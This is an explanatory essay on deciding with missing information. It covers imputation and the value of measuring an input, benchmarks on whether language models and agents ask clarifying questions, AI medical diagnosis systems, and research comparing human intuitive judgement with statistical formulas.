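Someone asks a language model how many 60-centimetre square tiles they need for a living room 6 metres long. The answer depends on the room's width, which the question leaves out. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce underspecified questions, which are clear but omit information needed to answer them.

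A model can respond to a missing input in three ways. It can guess the value without saying so, for instance by treating the room as square and answering "100". It can state its assumption ("100, if the room is also 6 metres wide"). Or it can ask how wide the room is. The first two answers give the same number, but only the second shows the user what might be wrong with it. The mirages discussed earlier, in which models described images they had never received, were guesses of the first kind.

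### Filling in empty cells

Most statistical models take a table with a row for each patient and a column for each input. A model can't obtain a missing value itself, so its developers decide in advance how to handle empty cells. They usually use imputation, which fills the cell with an estimate, such as the column's average or a value predicted from the patient's other results. The model then treats the estimate as a measurement. Multiple imputation preserves more of the uncertainty by filling the cell several times with different plausible values, running the model on each version and averaging the predictions.

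For the patient in the first section with a positive test A and no test B, this average would be about 1/3, the same figure found there. This is correct if the reason B is missing is unrelated to whether the patient is ill.

Following Donald Rubin's 1976 work, statisticians distinguish three kinds of reason why data are missing. If a laboratory drops one tube in twenty, its results are missing completely at random. If a clinic does test B less often on younger patients and records everyone's age, the results are "missing at random", a confusing name that means the recorded information accounts for the pattern of gaps. If the gaps also depend on something relevant that was not recorded, the results are missing not at random. Imputation from the recorded inputs can deal with the first two cases, but it needs further assumptions to deal with the third.

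In the third case, test B is missing because the doctor wasn't worried about the patient. Of the 270 people with a positive result on test A, 90 are ill. Suppose that 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy look unwell, and that the doctor orders B only for those who look unwell, but nobody records how they look. She orders it for 72 ill people and 36 healthy ones. Of the 162 people without a B result, 18 are ill, so their probability of disease is 11%, but imputation from test A would still give 33%.

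A developer can add a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 when the cell is empty and 0 otherwise. A model trained with it can learn the figure of 11% from past records, because the empty cell works as a proxy for the doctor's impression. Like other proxies, it can fail when conditions change. If the clinic runs out of test B and no patient gets it, an empty cell no longer carries any information about the patient. The true probability is 33% again, but the model still predicts 11%. Somebody has to know why the cell is empty to choose between the two figures.

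### When an input is worth measuring

The doctor could also do the missing test. Whether she should depends on how much better her decisions would be. Call the harm from an outcome its loss. The expected loss of a decision is the average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. If d is the decision, L its loss and u the unmeasured input, the value of measuring u is

min over d of E[L(d) | x_S] − E[min over d of E[L(d) | x_S, u]],

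where E means the expected value. The first term is the lowest expected loss she can achieve with what she knows. The second is the expected loss if she learns u first and then makes the best decision for that value. Measuring u is worthwhile if the difference is larger than the cost of the measurement.

Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 10, a needless treatment as a loss of 4 in the same units, and a correct decision as no loss. After a positive A, the expected losses are as follows.

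| Test B | Patients | Treat | Don't treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | 270 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Positive | 99 | 0.73 | 8.18 |
| Negative | 171 | 3.79 | 0.53 |

Without B, the doctor should treat everyone, at an average loss of 2.67. (In the first section, her best option was to call everyone healthy, but there the two kinds of error counted equally.) With B, she treats only the patients who test positive, and her average loss falls to 0.73 × 99/270 + 0.53 × 171/270, or 0.60. Test B is therefore worth doing if it costs less than 2.07.

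After a negative A, the doctor has no reason to do test B, even if it is free. Only 10 of those 730 people are ill, so the probability of disease is about 1.4%. A positive B would raise it to 11%, which makes B a relevant input by the definition in the first section. But treatment has the lower expected loss only when the probability is above 4/14, or about 29%, so she would leave the patient untreated whatever the result.

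A language model that receives an incomplete question faces a similar choice. It seldom has exact probabilities or losses, but asking for the missing information is worthwhile when the reply could improve its answer enough to justify the interruption.

### Mathematics problems with a piece missing

Huang and colleagues tested how often models request missing information by removing either the goal or one premise from ordinary mathematics problems, creating 1,311 incomplete problems. In one example, the original problem is to convert a bicycle's speed of 20 feet per minute to inches per second. Without the goal, the problem says only that a bicycle is travelling at 20 feet per minute.

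They tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model received the problems once without instructions and once with an instruction to ask for any information it needed. Overall, the models asked for information roughly 25% of the time without the instruction and roughly 50% with it. The table gives the percentages for problems adapted from MATH 500, a widely used test set.

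| Model | Premise missing: no instruction | Premise missing: told to ask | Goal missing: no instruction | Goal missing: told to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.1 | 48.7 | 4.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 Plus | 21.6 | 51.6 | 35.5 | 58.1 |
| o3-mini | 27.4 | 50.7 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 34.2 | 55.7 | 15.8 | 48.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.7 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 44.9 |

Part of the problem was therefore that the models didn't treat asking as an option. They rarely asked about complete problems, at most about 8% of the time even with the instruction, so they weren't asking at random. Without instructions, when they failed to ask about a missing premise in the MATH 500 problems, they reasoned for 1.3 to 2.6 times as long as on complete problems. They may have detected a difficulty and tried to work around it, but a user who saw only the final answer would not know.

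DeepSeek R1 rewrote the problems and checked that they were incomplete. People reviewed only a sample, so a few problems may still have had a definite answer. That could explain some of the cases where models produced no clarifying question, but it is unlikely to explain half of them.

A model can give inconsistent answers even when asked directly whether it has enough information. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) gave a model a report that Metallica's earnings in 2004 had risen to $43.1 million because of a tour, and asked whether this was enough to determine what the band earned from the tour. In one run the model said no, because the total might include other income. In another it said yes, which was the dataset's official answer. The first answer is arguably more careful, so some of the inconsistency comes from questions that leave unclear what counts as enough information.

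Jain and Garimella propose asking a model five times what is missing, taking the most typical reply, and having a second model check whether that information is really absent. This method was more accurate than two existing methods on nine of eleven sets of questions, with the largest gain on questions about BBC articles (79% against 67%). It was much worse on the other two sets, scoring 58% against 78% on one of them.

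### Several missing inputs

If a question lacks more than one input, a model also has to judge when it has asked enough. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define k as the smallest number of unknown inputs that will settle the answer in every case. Suppose an animal that swims could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Here k is 3, because the model may need to know whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. If the animal has gills, it must be the shark, and the model doesn't need the other two inputs.

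The MT-InfoSeek benchmark, published in August 2026, contains 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most problems, the model chooses one unknown input per turn from a list, receives its value, and then either chooses another or answers. The main models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and three smaller models with public parameters.

MT-InfoSeek measures whether the information a model collected was enough to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer was right. Accuracy alone can be misleading because models can guess. On an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters was right in roughly 60–70% of cases before asking any questions. To prevent this, MT-InfoSeek pairs the same starting information with different hidden answers, so that always guessing the most likely answer fails.

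Recent models reliably solved school mathematics problems with several missing quantities, so the researchers had to write harder ones. The weak results from 2025 may therefore be partly due to older models, and partly to those models not being given a list of possible questions. On the harder problems, performance fell as k, the number of missing inputs, increased. In logic problems with two missing inputs, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking too soon. The models solved the logic problems when they received the missing values at the start, so a lack of reasoning ability did not cause these failures.

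Telling the models the true k helped only slightly, so they also had trouble working out which inputs they needed. A wrong first question did little harm if the model kept looking for relevant inputs. But in the medical problems, one finding determines which test matters next, and models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they collected everything.

### Agents that carry on regardless

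An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web or editing files. A wrong guess early in a task can waste all the work that follows. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out, the study compared 176 first queries by three junior researchers with the later queries that led to a satisfactory report. The first queries often lacked the scope of the question (45%), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%).

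They then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks and sorted the agents' responses into three categories. These are the results for ResearchQA, the largest of the three sets, with all three kinds of information removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
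| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The reports scored 60–65% lower on how well they met the needs in the original query. Their citations still supported their claims about as often as before, in the two agents and two benchmarks where the researchers could check, so verifying the citations would not have revealed that a report addressed the wrong question. For example, when a query about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs.

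Some cases of "no awareness" are probably not failures. A question about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug is complete, though broader than the one the user had in mind, and no agent could know that the user cared about tonsils. The scores measure how much harm an omission does more reliably than whether the agent should have noticed it.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the missing input. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise a gap mainly when it is serious, and that the gaps they overlook may be easier to fill correctly, so the difference doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm.

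In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare what happens when different parts of a task are missing. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and wrote six incomplete versions of each. In these versions, the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or a constraint (such as which data are off limits) was either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families on each version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success if the agent finished the task and obeyed the constraints in the full version.

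| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed the constraints | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal reduced completion the most, although the low figure includes runs in which an agent sensibly paused to ask. A missing constraint reduced success the most. Agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule the agent hadn't been told about. Agents could have obeyed the rule only by being cautious, getting lucky or asking.

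The agents seldom asked about the missing input. On the incomplete versions, they asked at an average rate of 26.6% in one harness, NullClaw, and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three. Nobody replied to the questions, but the researchers estimated the effect of replies by substituting each agent's results on the complete task. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent can't get far without a goal, while a task still looks complete without its constraint.

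How well a model performed with full instructions did not predict how well it performed when information was missing. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions and the lowest averages across the incomplete versions. Someone choosing a model for work with vague instructions would need to test it on that kind of work.

### Asking too much

An agent could avoid most silent guesses by asking about everything, but each question interrupts somebody. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *LHAW*. They deleted information from tasks in three benchmarks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see which deletions mattered. The agents always failed some tasks without the information, had varied outcomes on others, and could infer what was missing in "benign" ones. The final set has 285 tasks. The agents could question a simulated user, which was another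 language model with access to the deleted information.

The table covers 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of software tool use. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Solved without the user | Solved with the user | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
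| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

(The last column is the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions.)

GPT-5.2 gained slightly more than Claude Opus 4.5 but asked far more questions. Because 20 of the 100 tasks were benign, it must have asked a question in at least 85% of its attempts at the benign ones too. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found excessive questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts that included a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

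But a low gain per question may not be a fault. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve on its 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much depends on the value of a user's time, and Pu and colleagues did not measure that.

One experiment tested whether an agent asks fewer questions when its instructions suggest that interruptions are unwelcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas with its normal instructions, and the answers raised its average score for partial progress by 23.3 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 questions to 186 therefore added 6.6 points,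 but the next 80 questions added only 2.3. A user who finds interruptions disruptive could reasonably prefer the busy-executive instructions.

The LHAW agents asked questions much more often than the agents in AM-Bench. The models and tasks were different, but the LHAW agents also had a tool specifically for asking. This difference and the effect of the instruction in the mathematics experiment suggest that how often a model asks depends heavily on its instructions and tools.

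Training can also improve the questions a model asks. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, whenever the answer to its question drew on information hidden from it. GPT-4o wrote a document from the answers, and the score was the share of requirements the document met. Training raised the score from 0.50 to 0.65, which was 18% higher than the score with questions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Training the same model to imitate sample conversations lowered the score to 0.46. However, the reward did not penalize interrupting the user, and the model could ask up to five questions, so it did not learn to judge whether a question was worth asking.

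### Choosing medical tests at a price

Sequential diagnosis combines these problems, because a doctor has to notice what she doesn't know, choose the most useful test and judge when to stop. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a benchmark for it from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The diagnostician, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

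A language model with the full case file reports test results and invents plausible ones for tests that the file doesn't mention, because replying "not available" revealed which tests did not lead toward the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis. A visit costs $300, and test prices come from a large US health system.

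In the researchers' own system, MAI-DxO, one model plays five roles. It ranks the most likely diseases, picks tests that would distinguish between them, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, objects to poor-value tests, and checks for errors. All the systems in the table except GPT-4o use OpenAI's o3 model.

| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
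| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 proposed a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests that did not reveal the hand sanitiser, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, confirmed it with a test for toxic alcohols, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

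The comparison with physicians is much less even than it looks from the accuracy figures. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source, mainly because the original cases are on the internet. In practice, they could have looked things up or consulted colleagues. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the systems' figures cover all 304, but this does not favour the systems, which generally did better on those 56. The results show that MAI-DxO is far better than an unaided generalist at diagnosing rare and puzzling diseases from text, but not that it is better than a hospital.

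None of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. This is like ignoring the harm of needless treatment in the two-test example. A system that flags a rare disease in every patient could do well on these cases but cause a lot of harm in an ordinary clinic.

The benchmark also reports accuracy and cost separately, without a price for a wrong diagnosis. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, combine them in one quantity to minimise,

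expected cost of all questions and tests + λ × probability of a wrong diagnosis,

where λ is the loss from a wrong diagnosis. This makes it possible to choose between versions of MAI-DxO. Combining several panels costs $4,788 more per case than the version with a budget and is right 5.6 percentage points more often. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong diagnosis costs more than about $85,500 ($4,788 / 0.056).

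Calculating the exact value of every test takes too long during a consultation, so Tan and colleagues' system, GraphDx, uses an approximation. For each test, it adds up how useful the findings that the test can check would be for separating the leading diseases, then divides the sum by a number that grows with the test's price and invasiveness. Because it scores tests one at a time, it could undervalue two tests that are informative only together, like the first two inputs in John and colleagues' example.

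Tan and colleagues also partially replicated MAI-DxO, with less favourable results. They ran it with three other models on 200 cases based on medical exam questions and 200 from real hospital records. With DeepSeek-V3 on the exam cases, it was more accurate than the model alone but cost $2,460 per case instead of $1,062, whereas in the original study it had made o3 cheaper. With Llama 3.3, a weaker model, it averaged only 5.4 out of 10, and on the hospital records it did poorly and its results varied widely. GraphDx did better at a lower cost throughout. But GraphDx is Tan and colleagues' own system, and their cases, models and simulated patient differed from those in the original study. Their results are good evidence that MAI-DxO's savings depend on the model and the cases, but they don't contradict the original figures for o3.

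## Comparing models with human intuitive judgement

A doctor deciding which test to order seldom calculates the value of each one, relying instead on her experience of similar patients. For decades, one group of psychologists studying such judgements emphasised how good they can be, while another emphasised how often they go wrong.

Gary Klein is one of the researchers who think more highly of intuitive judgement. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues studied how fire commanders choose what to do when they have no time to compare options. The researchers expected commanders to compare two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They recognised a familiar kind of fire, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and they considered another action only if they couldn't easily fix the first.

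This fits earlier research on chess, which estimated that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Herbert Simon, who took part in that research, later wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his definition of skilled intuition, a cue gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer.

Experts can't always say which cues they used. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but when interviewers went through particular cases with them, they found a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses were using these signs as proxies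 for the blood test, even though they were unaware of some of them.

Daniel Kahneman, often working with Amos Tversky, studied fast judgements that go wrong. Suppose someone guesses the final grades of Julie, a student who could read fluently at age four. The grades that come to mind are about as exceptional as her early reading, even though early reading is only weakly related to later grades. If the correlation were 0.3, and Julie's reading were two standard deviations above average (better than about 98% of children), the best linear prediction would put her grades only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. Kahneman also calls this kind of thinking a heuristic, but he means replacing a hard question with an easier one, rather than following a fixed rule such as take-the-best.

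### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman and Klein spent several years working out where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most things, including two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some of the available cues to predict the outcome, and people must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

An earlier review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau fits these conditions fairly well. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others.

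Either condition can fail without the other. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein think that such events are too complex to predict, in which case practice can't help. A skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding still follows physical laws, but the firefighters inside have never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves. Machine learning researchers would call this a distribution shift.

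People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One physician in the early twentieth century often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His predictions often came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so gave them the disease.

People can't tell by introspection whether the two conditions hold. A wrong intuition can feel as certain as a skilled one, and weak but consistent evidence tends to produce too much confidence. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's experience of it. This only indicates whether skill could have developed. To find out how accurate a particular person is, or whether a formula would do better, someone has to compare the judgements with what happened.

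### The lens model

Psychologists often compare models with human judgement using the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. A doctor can't directly observe how ill a patient is, so she infers it from cues such as temperature and pulse. In the model, these cues stand between her and the illness like a lens. Researchers fit two regressions to the same cues. One predicts how ill patients are, and its weights describe how the cues relate to illness. The other predicts the doctor's judgements, and its weights describe how she uses the cues.

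Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined the results of 259 such tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. (The version of *Determinants of linear judgment* published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) They used an equation from 1964 that breaks accuracy into four components:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²)).

Every term is a correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation.

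| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Accuracy: how closely the judgements follow the outcomes | 0.55 |
| G | Matching: how closely the two regressions' predictions agree | 0.81 |
| R_e | Predictability: how well the cues predict the outcomes | 0.79 |
| R_s | Consistency: how well the cues predict the judgements | 0.80 |
| C | How closely the errors of the two regressions agree | 0.05 |

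With these averages, the first part of the equation is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.51. The square root is 0.37, so the second part is 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.02, and the total is 0.53. The observed average is slightly higher, at 0.55, because multiplying averages is not the same as averaging products.

The first part shows three ways a judge can be inaccurate. The cues may not predict the outcome well, she may give them the wrong weights, or she may apply her weights inconsistently. The second part is positive when she knows something the regressions leave out. If she judges some patients to be more ill than her usual weights imply, and they turn out to be more ill than the cues suggest, she has probably noticed something the researchers did not measure. She may also have combined the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum can't express. A low R_s therefore does not always mean that a judge is careless.

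Estimates of people's accuracy depend heavily on the tasks sampled. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, a smaller analysis of 43 tasks, reports an average accuracy of 0.42, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were no more accurate than novices. Experts' weights matched the world less well than novices' weights (a G of 0.68 compared with 0.83), but their C was higher (0.17 compared with 0.03). The experts' tasks were also less predictable. After allowing for differences between tasks, they found that expertise was associated only with greater consistency.

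People improved with practice, but telling them the outcome after each judgement made no detectable difference. Telling them how the cues related to the outcome helped more. These results seem to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on feedback, but the learning experiments averaged only 103 trials, while a chess master practises for about 10,000 hours.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

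In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by clinicians, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predictions covered outcomes such as academic success, violence and patient relapse. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though, according to Kahneman and Klein, they used only part of the information available to the clinicians.

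In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with clinicians' judgement. The formula was better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and the clinicians were better in 8. The formulas and clinicians did not have the same inputs in every study. The formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades and suicide attempts, and in diagnosing throat infections. With ties in nearly half the studies, the formulas' overall advantage was not overwhelming, but a tie still favours the formula wherever it is cheaper to use.

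In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg compared clinicians with statistical models that used the same inputs. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The patients came from a set of 861 who had been diagnosed independently. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a regression that predicted the clinician's judgements, then applied it to new patients. The regressions were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they were fitted to.

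A regression trained only on a clinician's judgements can be more accurate than the clinician because it applies the clinician's weights the same way every time, whereas people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In the lens equation, this consistency raises R_s to 1, so accuracy becomes G × R_e. That product averages 0.64 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves.

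*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that a formula's weights hardly need to be right, and presents evidence that even equal weights predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reported that formulas whose weights had the right direction but were otherwise random predicted better than human judges, and better than regressions fitted to those judges' judgments. In these comparisons, someone had already put the predictors into numbers, and the judges typically worked from the same numbers as the formula.

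A small example shows why this is possible. When cues are independent of each other and on the same scale, G depends only on the two lists of weights. If b_j is the true weight of cue j and w_j is the weight the judge or formula gives it,

G = (sum of w_j × b_j) / (√(sum of w_j²) × √(sum of b_j²)).

Suppose three cues have true weights of 3, 2 and 1, and R_e is 0.79, the average above.

| Weights used | G | Accuracy when applied consistently |
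|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Using equal weights instead of the true ones lowers the score by only 0.06. Unless she had information outside the three cues, a judge who knew the true weights but had average consistency would score 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.63, less than the equal-weight formula. With average matching as well, she would score 0.51, below even the formula with its weights in reverse order. Only the formula that gets a cue's direction wrong scores lower. This also helps explain why tallying works on small samples.

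Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that people are inept. The comparisons between people and formulas mostly involved outcomes that nobody could predict well, and the formulas were often wrong too. None of these studies showed clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula had detected. Where such cues exist, people usually find them if they get good feedback. Formulas have an advantage when cues are weak, because statistics can detect weak cues and a formula uses them consistently. Formulas also have an advantage when cues are nearly perfect, because people's attention sometimes lapses.

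But a formula also requires people to know which variables to include, measure the outcome reliably and collect many similar cases, and the relationships between the variables and the outcome must not change before the formula is used. Firefighting meets few of these requirements, so the success of formulas in predicting college grades is weak evidence that one could replace a fire commander.

### The broken leg

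Some psychologists objected to statistical prediction because every patient is different. Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. As with the doctor who lacks test B, 80% is still the best available figure if nobody knows anything else relevant to the case, but Allport's objection is much stronger if somebody does.

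Meehl's example is a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. If it gives a 90% chance for this evening, but an acquaintance knows that the professor has just broken his leg, she should ignore the formula. Its designers could not easily have prevented the error by adding an input for broken legs, because too few professors in their data would have broken a leg. People can recognise that a rare fact like this matters without past examples of its effect on cinema visits, because they know what a broken leg is.

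It is hard to tell a real broken leg, meaning a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, from an imaginary one. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction means giving the opposite answer, so it improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. A clinician finds 10 real broken legs, and the formula is wrong about all of them. She also overrules it in 40 cases where she only thinks she knows something decisive, and the formula is right in 80% of those, its usual rate. She corrects 18 errors but introduces 32, so the number of correct predictions falls from 800 to 786.

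| Cases she overrules | Formula was wrong (she gains) | Formula was right (she loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real broken legs | 10 | 0 |
| 40 imaginary ones | 8 | 32 |

She gains 18 correct answers and loses 32, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78.6%, even though all 10 of her real discoveries were correct.

The lens model gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge usually contributes. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave people the cues and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. This suggests that the second group used information the researchers had not recorded. In tasks with more than three cues, the second group was also more accurate (0.62, compared with 0.46), though the two groups did different tasks.

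C would have to be much larger to justify choosing a judge over a regression that imitates her. With the other terms at their averages, the regression gains 0.13 through consistency (0.64 instead of 0.51) but loses the second part of the equation, which adds C × 0.37 for the judge. She is therefore more accurate only if C × 0.37 is more than 0.13, which requires a C of about 0.35, twice the average for experts. This is consistent with Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that the regressions were more accurate on average in every category of task they examined, but a particular expert with unusually good information could have a C above 0.35.

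One way to get both benefits is to let people assess the cues and have a formula combine them. In an early study of how psychiatric patients would respond to shock therapy, a formula clearly predicted better than the psychiatric staff, although it combined impressions of the kind that psychiatrists form in their ordinary work. Karelaia and Hogarth similarly suggest that assessing cues may be the key to people's best performances. A formula used this way still depends on human judgement for its inputs.

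### Testing for information the model lacks

People may have useful information that a formula lacks and still predict less accurately because they are inconsistent, so comparing overall accuracy can't show whether they have such information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether a person's predictions still carry information about the outcome once all of the algorithm's inputs are known. If they do, no algorithm restricted to those inputs could fully replace that person.

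The test compares cases that look the same to the algorithm. Imagine ten pairs of patients, where the two patients in each pair have identical inputs. In each pair, one patient turned out to need hospital treatment and the doctor had admitted only one. If she knew nothing beyond the inputs, she would have admitted the right patient about half the time, as if by tossing a coin. The probability of being right in at least nine of the ten pairs would be

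(10 + 1) / 2^10 = 11/1,024, or about 1%.

Nine correct choices would therefore be good evidence that she had noticed something else, though the test wouldn't show what. When there are many inputs, exact pairs are rare and researchers have to match patients who are only similar, so a small difference in the recorded inputs could explain some of her success.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors treating acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The inputs were deliberately unequal. The doctors could examine the patients, while the standard risk score they were compared with used a few recorded facts. The researchers found evidence that the doctors' decisions used information missing from the score. They argue that this is a reason for doctors to work with an algorithm even where it is much more accurate than they are. But someone still has to find a way to add the doctors'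 information without adding their errors.

Bail decisions show how hard it can be to compare models with human judgement. A judge in the United States has to decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, based largely on a prediction of whether the defendant would commit a crime or fail to return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared judges with a machine learning algorithm that used recorded facts such as the current charge and the criminal record. The judges had this information and could also see the defendant and hear the lawyers.

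Researchers cannot directly test whether an algorithm makes better release decisions than a judge, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose the algorithm would release someone whom the judge sent to jail. He may be harmless, or the judge may have noticed something alarming in court. If researchers assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, they ignore anything else the judge may have known about him.

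Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to compare an algorithm's decisions with theirs. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, so that every judge gets similar defendants. One judge releases 90 of every 100 and a stricter judge releases 80. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and let the algorithm choose 10 more to detain. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, and can compare them with the 80 whom the stricter judge released. Both groups were chosen from similar sets of 100 defendants, and researchers don't need to know how anyone who was jailed would have behaved. They can't use this comparison to learn what people whom even the lenient judge detained would do if released.

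In simulations, the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities. So whatever the judges learned in court did not make up for their errors. Some disagreements may not have been judges' mistakes, because a judge may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, for example by giving violent crimes more weight than missed court dates. The simulated drop in every category of crime partly answers this objection.

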